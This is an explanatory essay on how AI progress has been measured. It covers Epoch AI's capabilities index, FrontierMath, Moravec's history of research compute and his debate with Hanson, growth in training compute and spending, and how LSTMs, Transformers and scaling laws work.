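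### Epoch AI's index and the speed-up of 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI introduced in October 2025, combines many short-lived tests into one long scale. Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025* explains that the index draws on more than three dozen tests and uses at least four scores for each model. Two models can be compared without having taken the same test, as long as other models' scores link them.

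The statistics behind such a scale come from school examinations. In the version Epoch AI used for a related index of mathematics tests, a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability σ(a(θ − b)), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly, and one more unit of ability raises the chance to 73 per cent. Epoch AI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results at once, then rescales the abilities so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet sits at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

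Epoch AI found that the best models gained about 8 points a year on this scale before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also reports a smaller acceleration, of 40 per cent, in METR's time horizons in October 2024. Between these two dates, in September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before they answer.

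Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the finding more strictly by fitting eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity at a fixed date, to the early part of each series and checking how well each predicted the later part. On the index, METR's horizons and the mathematics index, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the evidence for a speed-up is stronger than the evidence for its shape. A fourth series, from a programming test called WeirdML, showed no speed-up. That test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and it has only a year of scores from before the reasoning models.

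The three series that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics tasks. A computer can check the answers to such tasks, so companies can train models by trial and error on a huge scale. The speed-up may not extend to other work.

Naam cites a rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80 per cent success. Epoch AI estimates that the index has risen by a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which would mean 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 130 days. METR's figure for models from 2023 on is 130.8 days. The match is unsurprising, because the two measures cover many of the same models and skills. However, the pace since late 2024 would look linear on the index but explosive in hours of time horizon.

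Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no available scale can settle which of them is right. Showing that progress is speeding up requires a scale whose steps represent equal amounts of improvement, like the equal degrees on a thermometer. Test scores can rank two models, but they don't measure how much better one is. This problem affects Epoch AI's finding of acceleration less than it would affect a raw test score, because series that researchers built in different ways show the same bend. But these series all assume that ability means solving harder or longer tasks.

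### The companies' own indexes in late 2026

In November 2026 the top two models on Epoch AI's index were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of its own employees.

AI companies can see stronger, unreleased models and keep their own indexes, which disagree about the latest pace. OpenAI's version of Epoch AI's index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, slightly above the 14 on Epoch AI's own, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). METR found that Anthropic's models have advanced at roughly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards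 Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Naam counters that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites two economists who trace much of the acceleration to higher spending.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its internal index had risen at a steady rate. It credited the above-trend score of its new Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). A month later the laboratory's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that AI's help in building its successors was driving the recent leap in the laboratory's models, according to Mathur's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026). The two statements can both be true if AI's help made up for the growing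 difficulty of finding gains, though a recent leap would fit poorly with a steady rate. Google's and Anthropic's indexes each cover only the company's own models, so neither can show whether the field as a whole sped up.

### FrontierMath and the short life of tests

Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024, a set of several hundred unpublished problems that mathematicians wrote to be hard for AI, with answers that a program can check. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2 per cent. In August 2025 GPT-5 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, solved 19 per cent. By September 2026 the best score was 94 per cent, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026).

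Part of the apparent leap in such a curve comes from measuring performance in percentages. Suppose a model's ability rises by one unit a year on the examination scale above, and every question on a test is equally difficult. If the model starts three units below that difficulty, its yearly scores are 5, 12, 27, 50, 73, 88 and 95 per cent. The yearly gain rises from 7 points to 23 and falls back to 7, although ability grows at a constant rate. Scores on FrontierMath covered the whole distance in under two years, which requires fast progress, but the scores alone are not enough to tell whether the pace was increasing.

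The choice of tests adds to the effect. Researchers build a new test because current models have mastered the old one, and they keep the questions that those models get wrong. Scores on each new test therefore start near the bottom, just before the steep part of the curve. A series of such tests would show one steep rise after another even if progress were steady. Epoch AI has added a harder fourth tier to FrontierMath and a separate set of problems that mathematicians have not solved.

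Epoch AI estimates that models now tend to reach a test's ceiling within one to three years. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that leading companies disclose less than they used to and that independent testing does not always confirm their figures.

The indexes that combine short tests cannot cover the earlier years that long-serving researchers remember. Epoch AI's index begins in December 2021, and Epoch AI advises caution with anything before 2023. METR's begins in 2019. Extending it backwards at a doubling time of 196.5 days would reduce GPT-2's two-second time horizon to about a quarter of a second in June 2017, when the Transformer paper appeared, which is absurd because no programming task takes a person so little time.

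## How much computing power AI researchers had

Most records of test scores begin in the late 1980s or later, but records of computing power go back to the first AI programs. In the late 1990s the roboticist Hans Moravec worked out how much computing power a typical AI laboratory had owned in each decade, measured in MIPS (millions of instructions per second). In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he concluded that research on intelligent machines had "marked time for thirty" of its first fifty years.

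### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

He estimated that computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, while the computing power available to an individual AI program stayed at about 1 million instructions per second (MIPS).

| Period | Typical machine in AI research | Price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| late 1950s | IBM 704 | that of a supercomputer | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
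| 1960s | DEC PDP-1 and PDP-6 | a few million dollars | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | DEC PDP-10 | about $1 million | just under 1 MIPS |
| early 1980s | DEC VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| late 1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | about 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | cheap personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |
| 1994 | personal machines | – | 30 MIPS |
| 1998 | personal machines | – | 500 MIPS |

Over these thirty years, the computing speed a dollar could buy rose several thousandfold, but the price of the machine an AI researcher worked on fell by about as much, so the machine's speed stayed about the same.

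AI researchers used cheaper computers over time because funding shrank and more people shared it. In the 1950s the few AI centres had the largest computers of the day. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the American government kept supporting AI in case it suddenly succeeded, but only moderately. Military research money dropped sharply around the end of the Vietnam war, and laboratories spent the 1970s on ageing equipment. Stanford's AI laboratory got a 1.5-MIPS machine late in the decade only because DEC donated it. Funding recovered somewhat in the 1980s, but more groups shared it. When workstations arrived, researchers were delighted to each have a computer without queuing, though it still ran at 1 MIPS. By 1990 a 1-MIPS machine cost so little that nobody needed to buy a cheaper one. From then on, AI programs benefited from every improvement in chips, and the computing power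 available to them doubled each year.

Moravec's *Power and Presence* (1998), a chapter of his book on robots, gives slightly different figures. It puts the price of machines in the mid-1960s at $10 million and dates 30 MIPS to 1995 instead of 1994. *AI's Sudden Boil*, a later version of his chart, extends the yearly doubling to 1,000 MIPS in 2000. These differences are small compared with a thousandfold rise in ten years.

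Moravec also described what each level of computing power allowed. In computer vision, 1 MIPS was enough to track a white line or a white spot on a mottled background, 10 MIPS to follow a patch of grey shades, which is enough to guide a missile, and 100 MIPS to follow a road. At 1 MIPS, the best programs were tuned by hand for efficiency. At 100 MIPS, a program could weigh many hypotheses but had too many adjustable settings for a programmer to set, so learning from examples worked better. Programs for reading printed text changed in the same way, from hand-built detectors for parts of letters at 10 MIPS to systems that learned unusual typefaces at 100. If he is right, older AI relied on hand-written rules partly because computers were small.

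In 1996 a program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to settle for sixty years. The run took five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and would have taken nearly five years on a 1-MIPS machine.

For these figures, Moravec chose the typical machine for each decade himself and did not survey laboratories. Anders Sandberg, who commented on the paper, objected that MIPS depends heavily on the type of computer and the test program. Moravec answered that the standard tests usually agreed within a factor of two. An error of that size would not hide a hundred-thousandfold rise. The flat line also leaves out well-funded industrial groups such as IBM's speech team, which had a mainframe.

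### Chess as the exception

Moravec (1998) made an exception for chess. He explains in the caption to his chart in *The big freeze* that the game's prestige attracted the resources of large computer companies. IBM, Control Data, AT&T, Cray and Intel all sponsored chess programs, because a winning machine brought millions of dollars' worth of free advertising. Some Control Data and Cray supercomputers played chess during testing, before the makers shipped them to nuclear weapons laboratories. Moravec believed that oil exploration and intelligence gathering also had regular access to the largest computers, though their results were mostly secret.

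He put Deep Blue at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS. It examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions for each, so matching it would have taken 3.2 trillion instructions a second. Personal computers in 1997 ran at a little over 100 MIPS, so Deep Blue had perhaps 30,000 times the computing power available to an ordinary AI program, although only for chess.

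This makes chess a poor guide to the rest of the field. If the computing power of chess programs grew at the average rate of 38 per cent a year that Thompson and colleagues found, it rose about 16,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, while other AI programs stayed at 1 MIPS. The longest and straightest performance record in AI comes from chess, which had unusually good hardware. Elsewhere, any gains in those decades had to come mostly from better ideas and more careful programming.

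### Hanson's objections

Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asked whether the pace of AI progress was supposed to depend on the median researcher's computer or the best-equipped researcher's. If it was the median researcher's, he argued, a sponsor could speed up AI greatly by giving supercomputers to a few people and firing everyone else. If it was the best-equipped researcher's, a record of typical machines proved little, and Moravec needed to show what the largest machines in AI had been between 1960 and 1990. Hanson thought that some researchers had used Connection Machines, computers with thousands of small processors, before 1990.

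Hanson also doubted that most of AI was short of computing power. Progress in chess, image analysis, speech recognition and handwriting recognition had kept pace with hardware, but many AI researchers had avoided those areas because they looked limited by hardware. They preferred problems that seemed limited by how much a program knew about the world, and blamed slow progress on the amount of knowledge still to encode. Hanson saw no reason why faster machines should speed up that work.

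Moravec replied the same day that the main obstacle had been money, although some AI researchers, following the field's founder John McCarthy, had also thought large machines unnecessary. All the millions that sponsors had spent on AI over decades would not have bought one serious supercomputer, let alone maintained it. Robotics groups had tried to build cheap special-purpose machines for vision, but these took about five years to become usable, and by then ordinary computers offered the same power for less.

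Several AI centres had received a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. Moravec spent a sabbatical in 1992 at the company that made it and tried half a dozen ways of running his robot's mapping program on it. The processors exchanged data so slowly that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, twice the speed of the workstation on his desk. He said that other users had the same experience. For heavy jobs, he and many others ran learning programs for weeks on a few dozen workstations borrowed over the holidays.

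He then considered pooling computers. If someone had confiscated the computers of 99 per cent of AI sites and given them to the remaining 1 per cent, each remaining site would have had a hundred times the power, a lead of about seven years with power doubling yearly. But the political fallout would probably have cut funding by 90 per cent. Hanson pointed out that by Moravec's own logic the remaining sites would still have gained. Hanson's arithmetic was right, since a tenth of a hundredfold gain is a tenfold gain, or a lead of more than three years.

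Moravec answered the question about knowledge less directly. He said that the founders had made a giant mistake in trying to reproduce only the conscious surface of thought. He argued that most human skill is unconscious, and that reproducing it would take both trillions of operations a second and trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether the rule about hardware also held for gathering that knowledge. Moravec granted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers were given enormous computing power overnight, and that bigger systems would need far more experiment and data. He still thought that computing power set the pace of progress under the conditions of 1998.

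### Four ways to spend the same budget

Four days later Moravec turned his intuition into a small model. In it, a researcher and a basic computer with support each cost $100,000 a year. In year 1 that sum buys 100 MIPS of computing, and the price of computing halves every year. Human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, which is a million times more, or about twenty doublings. With 1,000 researchers the effort costs $200 million a year. The table shows his four scenarios, and its last column gives the number of researchers multiplied by the years they would have.

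| Researchers | Computing power for each | Hardware is sufficient in | Researcher-years by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1× | year 20 | 20,000 |
| 500 | 2× | year 19 | 9,500 |
| 125 | 8× | year 17 | 2,125 |
| 10 | 100× | year 14 | 140 |

Dismissing 99 per cent of the researchers would save only six years, because computing power doubles every year without extra spending, so each doubling of a researcher's computer budget saves just one year. Moravec redistributed only the half of the budget that paid for computers. Spending the saved salaries on hardware as well would give the remaining ten researchers nearly 200 times the basic power, but would save only one more year.

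The model estimates when the hardware would be ready, but not whether ten people could make the necessary discoveries by then. Moravec thought they could not, because much in research depends on luck, and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". Hanson replied that a complete model had to include the number of trials the work needed, the cost of each, and how the rate of success depended on both researchers and machines. Without some penalty for crowding, he noted, the cheapest plan would be to stop all research until the hardware became affordable, then hire millions of people that day.

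Neither man had data for such a model, and the exchange ended there. Some evidence on both objections emerged over the next two decades. Companies did give small groups far more powerful machines than other researchers had, as in Hanson's thought experiment, and those groups moved ahead quickly. Language models also made his distinction between knowledge and computing power less clear, because a network that predicts text picks up facts that programmers once expected to enter by hand. This requires a large computer and a large body of text, and few researchers in 1998 had either.

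### Training compute since 1952

The best long record of compute covers outstanding systems, not typical ones. Epoch AI estimated the compute used to train 123 milestone systems published between 1952 and 2022. To qualify, a system had to learn from data, advance the state of the art and be notable in some way, such as by having more than 1,000 citations.

| Trend | Systems | Compute at start and end (FLOP) | Doubling time |
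|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | 19 | 3 × 10^4 to 2 × 10^14 | 21 months |
| 2010–2022, ordinary systems | 77 | 4 × 10^14 to 2 × 10^22 | 5.6 months |
| late 2015–2022, very large systems | 16 | 4 × 10^21 to 8 × 10^23 | 10 months |

For the years before 2010, the study gives a doubling time of 20 months in the abstract, 18 in the conclusion and 21.3 in its main results. Growth from 3 × 10^4 to 2 × 10^14 FLOP over 58 years means a doubling time of 21.3 months, so the 18 looks like a mistake. The rate is close to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

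The evidence for a change around 2010 is strong, because the fitted growth rates before and after differ greatly and moving the boundary to 2012 barely alters them. The evidence that very large systems form a separate class is weaker. These systems, starting with AlphaGo in late 2015, used 100 to 1,000 times the compute of the ordinary trend. The researchers first picked them by eye, then chose a threshold to match, and they say they are not confident in the distinction. The records also include only the final training run, not the trial runs before it.

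Individual estimates can be far off. A 2021 analysis found that GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program. In a later Epoch AI list, the ratio is almost 500. The two figures may differ because only one counts the games AlphaGo Zero played against itself, which used much of its compute.

The same list shows that the Transformer was a small system by the standards of its day.

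| System | Date | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Google's LSTM translation model | September 2014 | 5.6 × 10^19 |
| GNMT, Google's next translation system | September 2016 | 6.6 × 10^21 |
| Transformer | June 2017 | 7.4 × 10^18 |
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 1.8 × 10^19 |
| BERT-Large | October 2018 | 2.8 × 10^20 |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.9 × 10^21 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 |

GNMT came out nine months before the Transformer and used about 900 times as much compute. From GNMT to GPT-3, compute grew 47-fold in under four years, or almost threefold a year. From the Transformer to GPT-3, it grew 42,000-fold in under three years. Someone who followed Transformer models would therefore have seen much faster growth than the steady, rapid growth seen by someone who followed Google's largest language systems.

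Epoch AI found the same climb in a wider sample of language models, using data up to May 2024. The compute of notable language models grew about 9.5-fold a year after June 2017, roughly twice as fast as for notable AI systems in general, probably because language models started small and caught up with the largest game and vision systems. After they caught up, around mid-2020, growth among the largest language models slowed to about fivefold a year. Growth among the largest AI systems of all kinds had already slowed to about fourfold a year around 2018. The compute records therefore support a change in trend near 2010 for AI as a whole and another between 2017 and 2020 for language models, though data on language models before 2017 are scarce.

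### Why the two records disagree

The compute used by Epoch AI's milestone systems doubled every 21 months from 1960 to 1990, which multiplied it about 120,000 times. Moravec wrote that the computing power available to AI programs did not grow over the same thirty years. Both can be true because the milestones are exceptional systems, while Moravec described what an ordinary researcher had. The milestones' compute grew about as fast as the power of computers in general, which Moravec said rose a hundred-thousandfold, so the milestones came from people who could use better machines as they appeared.

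The measures also differ, because training compute depends on how long a program runs, whereas MIPS is a speed. A 1-MIPS machine carries out 60 million instructions in a minute and about 600 billion in a week, so a researcher could raise training compute ten-thousandfold on the same computer by running a program for longer. The nineteen milestones span 58 years, or about one every three years, which is too few to show what happened within any single decade.

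Ordinary researchers did not permanently close the gap in computing power after 1990. In September 2017 a group from Duke University and Microsoft published a notable language model that had taken 3.4 × 10^15 FLOP to train. AlphaGo Zero, published a month later, took at least 190,000 times as much. Two people working in AI that autumn could have had very different ideas of how fast the field's resources were growing.

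The flat computing power that Moravec describes can explain slow progress only for people who worked before 1990. By 1997, the power of desktop computers was already doubling every year, yet researchers who started then remember slow, even gains. Chess shows how that can happen, because playing strength there rises with the logarithm of computing power, so each doubling adds roughly the same amount.

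### What faster growth in compute does to a score

In the chess record, each tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points. If compute grows by a factor of g each year and the return per tenfold increase stays the same, the yearly gain is 242 × log₁₀ g points. If compute doubles every six months, g is 4 and the yearly gain is 242 × 0.602, or about 146 points. The table lists the yearly gains for the other growth rates.

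| Growth in compute | Factor per year | Elo points per year |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's AI programs, 1960–1990 | 1 | 0 |
| chess programs | 1.38 | 34 |
| milestone systems before 2010 | 1.48 | 41 |
| Moravec's AI programs after 1990 | 2 | 73 |
| doubling every six months | 4 | 146 |
| largest language models since 2020 | 5 | 169 |

If programs gain 34 points a year, a new one should score 55 per cent against last year's and 73 per cent against one from five years ago. If they gain 146 points a year, it should score 70 per cent and more than 98 per cent. Progress is linear in both cases, but 4.3 times as fast in the second.

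The stricter check on the chess ratings gave 93 points per tenfold increase in compute, which makes the yearly gains 13 points at the slower growth rate and 56 at the faster one. The ratio is still 4.3, because it depends only on the two growth rates. The weak point is the assumption that returns stay the same, which chess alone cannot establish for speech, vision or language. If returns do stay the same, progress should have sped up when compute growth did, around 2010 to 2012, as it did on ImageNet and Switchboard.

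### Graphics processors and company budgets

In 1998 one of Moravec's readers, David Villa, asked why nobody spent $20 million on a supercomputer just to prove that human-level AI was possible. Moravec answered that it would take at least hundreds of millions, and that nobody with that much money thought a return was likely. He was content to wait, because computers improved exponentially over time, while spending more increased computing power only linearly.

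Two things changed that calculation. The first was graphics processors, chips designed to draw images on screens. They do the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once, and training a neural network consists largely of such arithmetic. In 1998 Moravec had named graphics hardware as a case where special-purpose chips were worthwhile, though not for AI. In 2005 researchers described using it for machine learning, and by 2006 researchers had trained image-recognition networks on it. According to Epoch AI, training large models on graphics processors was common by 2010. Unlike the Connection Machine, graphics processors already had a mass market that paid for their development.

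Much of the early growth may have come from researchers using capacity that already existed. Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that deep-learning experiments before 2018 were small compared with the hardware available, so researchers could scale up quickly on modest groups of graphics processors. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters, and growth slowed.

By then companies were paying for the computing power. The first thirteen systems in the list of models since 2010, up to June 2012, all came from universities and research institutes. From then until mid-2022, a company was involved in every system that took more than 10^23 FLOP to train. Epoch AI found that since 2018, chips have become 1.41 times faster each year, developers have used 1.69 times as many, and training runs have lasted 1.53 times as long. More chips and longer runs both cost money, and together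 they account for nearly three-quarters of the growth in compute.

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with chips and staff as the biggest items. The latest estimate, in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated in November), is that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and that the compute behind leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending thus accounts for almost four-fifths of the growth in compute. Moravec had expected budgets to stay roughly level while chips improved, but budgets grew faster than chip performance.

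### Who pays now

The largest training run with a public estimate was for xAI's Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. That is almost 70 million times the compute used to train the original Transformer.

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to a November 2026 estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic's spending is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). These sums also cover serving customers and running experiments, so they overstate spending on training.

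The companies have committed to spending much more. Anthropic's amended filing for its stock-market listing shows commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* lists the main suppliers as Broadcom (about $161 billion), Google ($121 billion), SpaceX's AI unit (up to $120.5 billion) and Amazon ($110 billion). About $70 billion of the total is due within a year, and Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September.

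Developers rent much of their computing power, so other companies and their lenders pay for the buildings and chips up front. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a data centre drawing one gigawatt costs about $38 billion to build and equip. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows the largest cloud companies' yearly investment rising from $97 billion in 2020 to $777 billion in 2026.

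Outside investors have also begun to pay for computing power. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion, which the company announced when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. In the largest deal, lenders pay for chips that Anthropic leases for five years, and Broadcom, which profits from the chips, covers most of the loss if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders with that protection accepted 5.75 per cent interest on their largest loan, while those without it wanted 8.5 per cent. The answer to Villa's question from 1998 is that investors will now pay for enormous computers before anyone has shown that the machines earn their cost.

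### How long the growth can last

Growth this fast faces several limits within a few years. One is the length of training runs, because a developer planning to train for more than about nine months does better to wait for newer chips and methods. Epoch AI expects the leading developers to reach that point around 2027, which would cut the growth by about a third unless they compensate with more chips.

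The leading developers' use of AI chips is growing faster than the supply, because they are taking a larger share of the world's AI compute. The computing capacity of newly sold AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since, and Epoch AI sees weak signs of further slowing. Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20 per cent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share would grow by a third each year, reaching about 41 per cent after two and a half years and 84 per cent after five. Soon after that, they could grow only as fast as the total.

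Epoch AI calculates that keeping up fourfold growth would then require more than doubling the world's investment in AI hardware every year, from a base that might be $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this would be possible only if AI made the whole economy grow much faster.

The cloud companies are close to spending more on investment than their operations bring in. In data up to early 2026, Epoch AI found that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing 70 per cent a year, while their operating cash flow was growing 23 per cent. At those rates, spending would exceed cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. The companies remain profitable and can borrow, but in the forecasts Vanguard shows, their investment stays nearly level from 2027 to 2030, at $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year.

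If spending stayed level, progress would continue, because companies would keep adding chips and the chips would keep improving. But developers could no longer rely on bigger budgets to make each training run larger. Epoch AI finds that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 49 per cent a year since 2023. If that were the only source of growth, the compute used in the largest training runs would double about every 21 months, as it did before 2010, and the gain in the chess example would fall from 169 points a year to 42.

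## Experiments on scale and the Transformer

The chess calculation was based on the assumption that a tenfold increase in compute always brings the same gain, whichever program uses it. This may not hold for language models, because extra compute can improve one network design's predictions faster than another's. Since 2017 researchers have tested this by training networks of many sizes and comparing their errors. Their results help separate the Transformer's contribution from the gains that more compute would have brought to any design.

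### How an LSTM reads a text

Language models take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An LSTM reads them one at a time and carries two lists of numbers from each token to the next. One list, the cell, is its memory. The other, the hidden state, is a working summary that the network uses to predict the next token.

For each token, the network combines the new token with the previous hidden state and computes three sets of numbers between 0 and 1, known as gates. The forget gate sets the share of each memory entry to keep, the input gate sets how much new information to add, and the output gate sets how much of the memory goes into the new hidden state. A single memory entry changes like this:

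new entry = forget gate × old entry + input gate × new information

If the old entry is 0.8, the forget gate 0.9, the input gate 0.5 and the new information 0.2, the new entry is 0.72 + 0.10 = 0.82.

A recurrent network can't start on token 500 until it has finished token 499, because it needs the hidden state from that step. A passage of 1,000 tokens therefore takes 1,000 consecutive steps, and extra processors don't shorten the wait. A computer can train on several passages at once, but only a few long passages fit in its memory. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017), the paper that introduced the Transformer, called this sequential computation the fundamental constraint of recurrent models.

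Distance is also a problem, because anything the network stores early must survive every later update. With a forget gate of 0.9 throughout, 35 per cent of a memory entry remains after ten tokens and about half a per cent after fifty. Training can push the gate close to 1 for entries worth keeping, but the memory has a fixed length, and a long text contains more than it can hold. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) compared LSTMs and Transformers trained on the same passages of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted the early tokens of a passage as well as the Transformers did, but predicted the later ones less well.

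### How a Transformer reads it

Many networks that read tokens step by step already had an extra component called attention, which compares tokens directly with one another. Vaswani and colleagues kept attention and dropped the step-by-step reading.

The network starts with a list of numbers for each token. It multiplies each list by three tables of weights, which it learns in training, and gets three new lists. The query represents the kind of information that would help in interpreting the token, the key represents what the token can contribute to others, and the value holds the contribution itself. The attention step is

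Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V are tables of the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the length of each query and key. For QKᵀ, the computer takes each query with each key, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products, so that a high total marks a good match. Dividing by √d keeps the totals from growing with the length of the lists, which would slow learning to a crawl. Softmax raises e to the power of each result and divides by the sum, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The network then uses these weights to average the values.

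Take the sentence "Ann hurt herself", with invented lists of length 4. Suppose the query for "herself" is (2, 1, 0, 1).

| Word | Key | Total of query × key | Divided by √4 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | (2, 1, 0, 1) | 6 | 3 | 0.67 |
| hurt | (0, 1, 3, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.09 |
| herself | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.24 |

The new list for "herself" is two-thirds Ann's value, with smaller shares of the other two, so the pronoun's position now holds information about Ann. If 500 words separated "Ann" and "herself", comparing them would still take a single step, although the weight would be divided among more words.

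The original Transformer did this eight times in parallel in each layer, with different weights, to pick up different kinds of relation at once. A small ordinary network then processed each position separately, and the model repeated these steps over six layers. Attention by itself ignores word order, so the designers added a pattern of numbers to each token's list to mark its position. To keep the model from seeing the words it had to predict, they set the scores for later tokens to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero.

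Graphics processors suit this design because QKᵀ is one large matrix multiplication, the operation they do best. In training, when the computer already has the whole text, each layer can process all the positions in a 1,000-token passage at once, although the six layers run in sequence. When writing new text, a Transformer produces one token at a time.

Attention doesn't always take less computation than a step-by-step network. For n tokens, each represented by a list of m numbers, attention needs about n² × m operations per layer, while a step-by-step network needs about n × m². With 50 tokens and lists of 512 numbers, that is 1.3 million operations for attention and 13 million for the step-by-step network. With 5,000 tokens, it is 13 billion for attention and 1.3 billion for the step-by-step network, and the Transformer's advantage then depends on spreading the larger workload over many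 processors.

Vaswani and colleagues tested the Transformer on translation. Their large model trained for three and a half days on eight graphics processors and scored 41.8 for English to French on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The best earlier score in their comparison was 41.29, from several networks working together that had taken about fifty times as much compute to train, by the paper's estimates. The paper also estimated that GNMT, Google's previous system, had taken about six times as much compute as the Transformer. Epoch AI later put that ratio at about 900, mainly because its estimate of GNMT's compute was much higher. It is not disputed that the Transformer scored higher with less compute, but the result came from translation models that were small by later standards.

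### The formula for scale

Researchers who study scale usually measure error by the loss. For each token, they take the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct one, drop the minus sign and average over the text. Perplexity, the measure on the Penn Treebank, is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 4.7 corresponds to a perplexity of about 110. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how the loss falls:

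loss = floor + constant × compute^(−exponent)

The floor exists because no reader, however good, could predict every next word. The exponent sets how quickly extra compute closes the gap to the floor.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, fitted the loss of small modern Transformers as 1.9 + 86.2 × C^−0.093, where C is compute in FLOP and 1.9 is the floor that the loss approaches as compute grows. The fitted loss is 4.70 at 10^16 FLOP, 4.16 at 10^17 and 3.73 at 10^18. Each tenfold increase in compute removes 19 per cent of the loss above the floor, so halving that part takes about 1,700 times as much compute.

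This is Liberman's rule with compute in place of time, and the two coincide when compute grows by the same factor every year.

### What three teams measured between 2017 and 2022

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), published six months after the Transformer paper, reported the first broad measurements of how performance changes with the amount of training data. The team, at the Chinese company Baidu, roughly doubled the data at each step and searched for the best model size each time. The experiments covered translation, language modelling, images and speech, and took the equivalent of roughly fifty years of computing on a single graphics processor.

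In all four fields, the error fell as a power of the amount of data, but the exponents differed greatly. For images the exponent was 0.309 on one standard error measure, so halving the error takes about nine times the data. For language models that predict words it was 0.0656, so halving the loss would take almost 39,000 times the data. This difference may help explain why image recognition improved quickly while language modelling on a small fixed text did not.

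The Baidu team also compared two step-by-step language models, the LSTM and the recurrent highway network, but tested no Transformer language models. The two models' exponents were nearly identical. Better designs lowered the whole curve without changing its slope, and the team concluded that researchers could test new designs on small data sets and expect the relative gains to carry over to large ones.

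Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained mainly Transformers. They varied the number of weights from 768 to 1.5 billion, the amount of training text from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and the shape of the network. Doubling the number of weights cut the loss by about 5 per cent. Loss fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.050, in a formula that set no minimum loss. The shape hardly affected the loss. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

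These laws held over many orders of magnitude. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that this let developers use small, cheap models to predict how a very expensive one would perform. For a company deciding whether to pay for a huge training run, such predictions were more useful than a better network.

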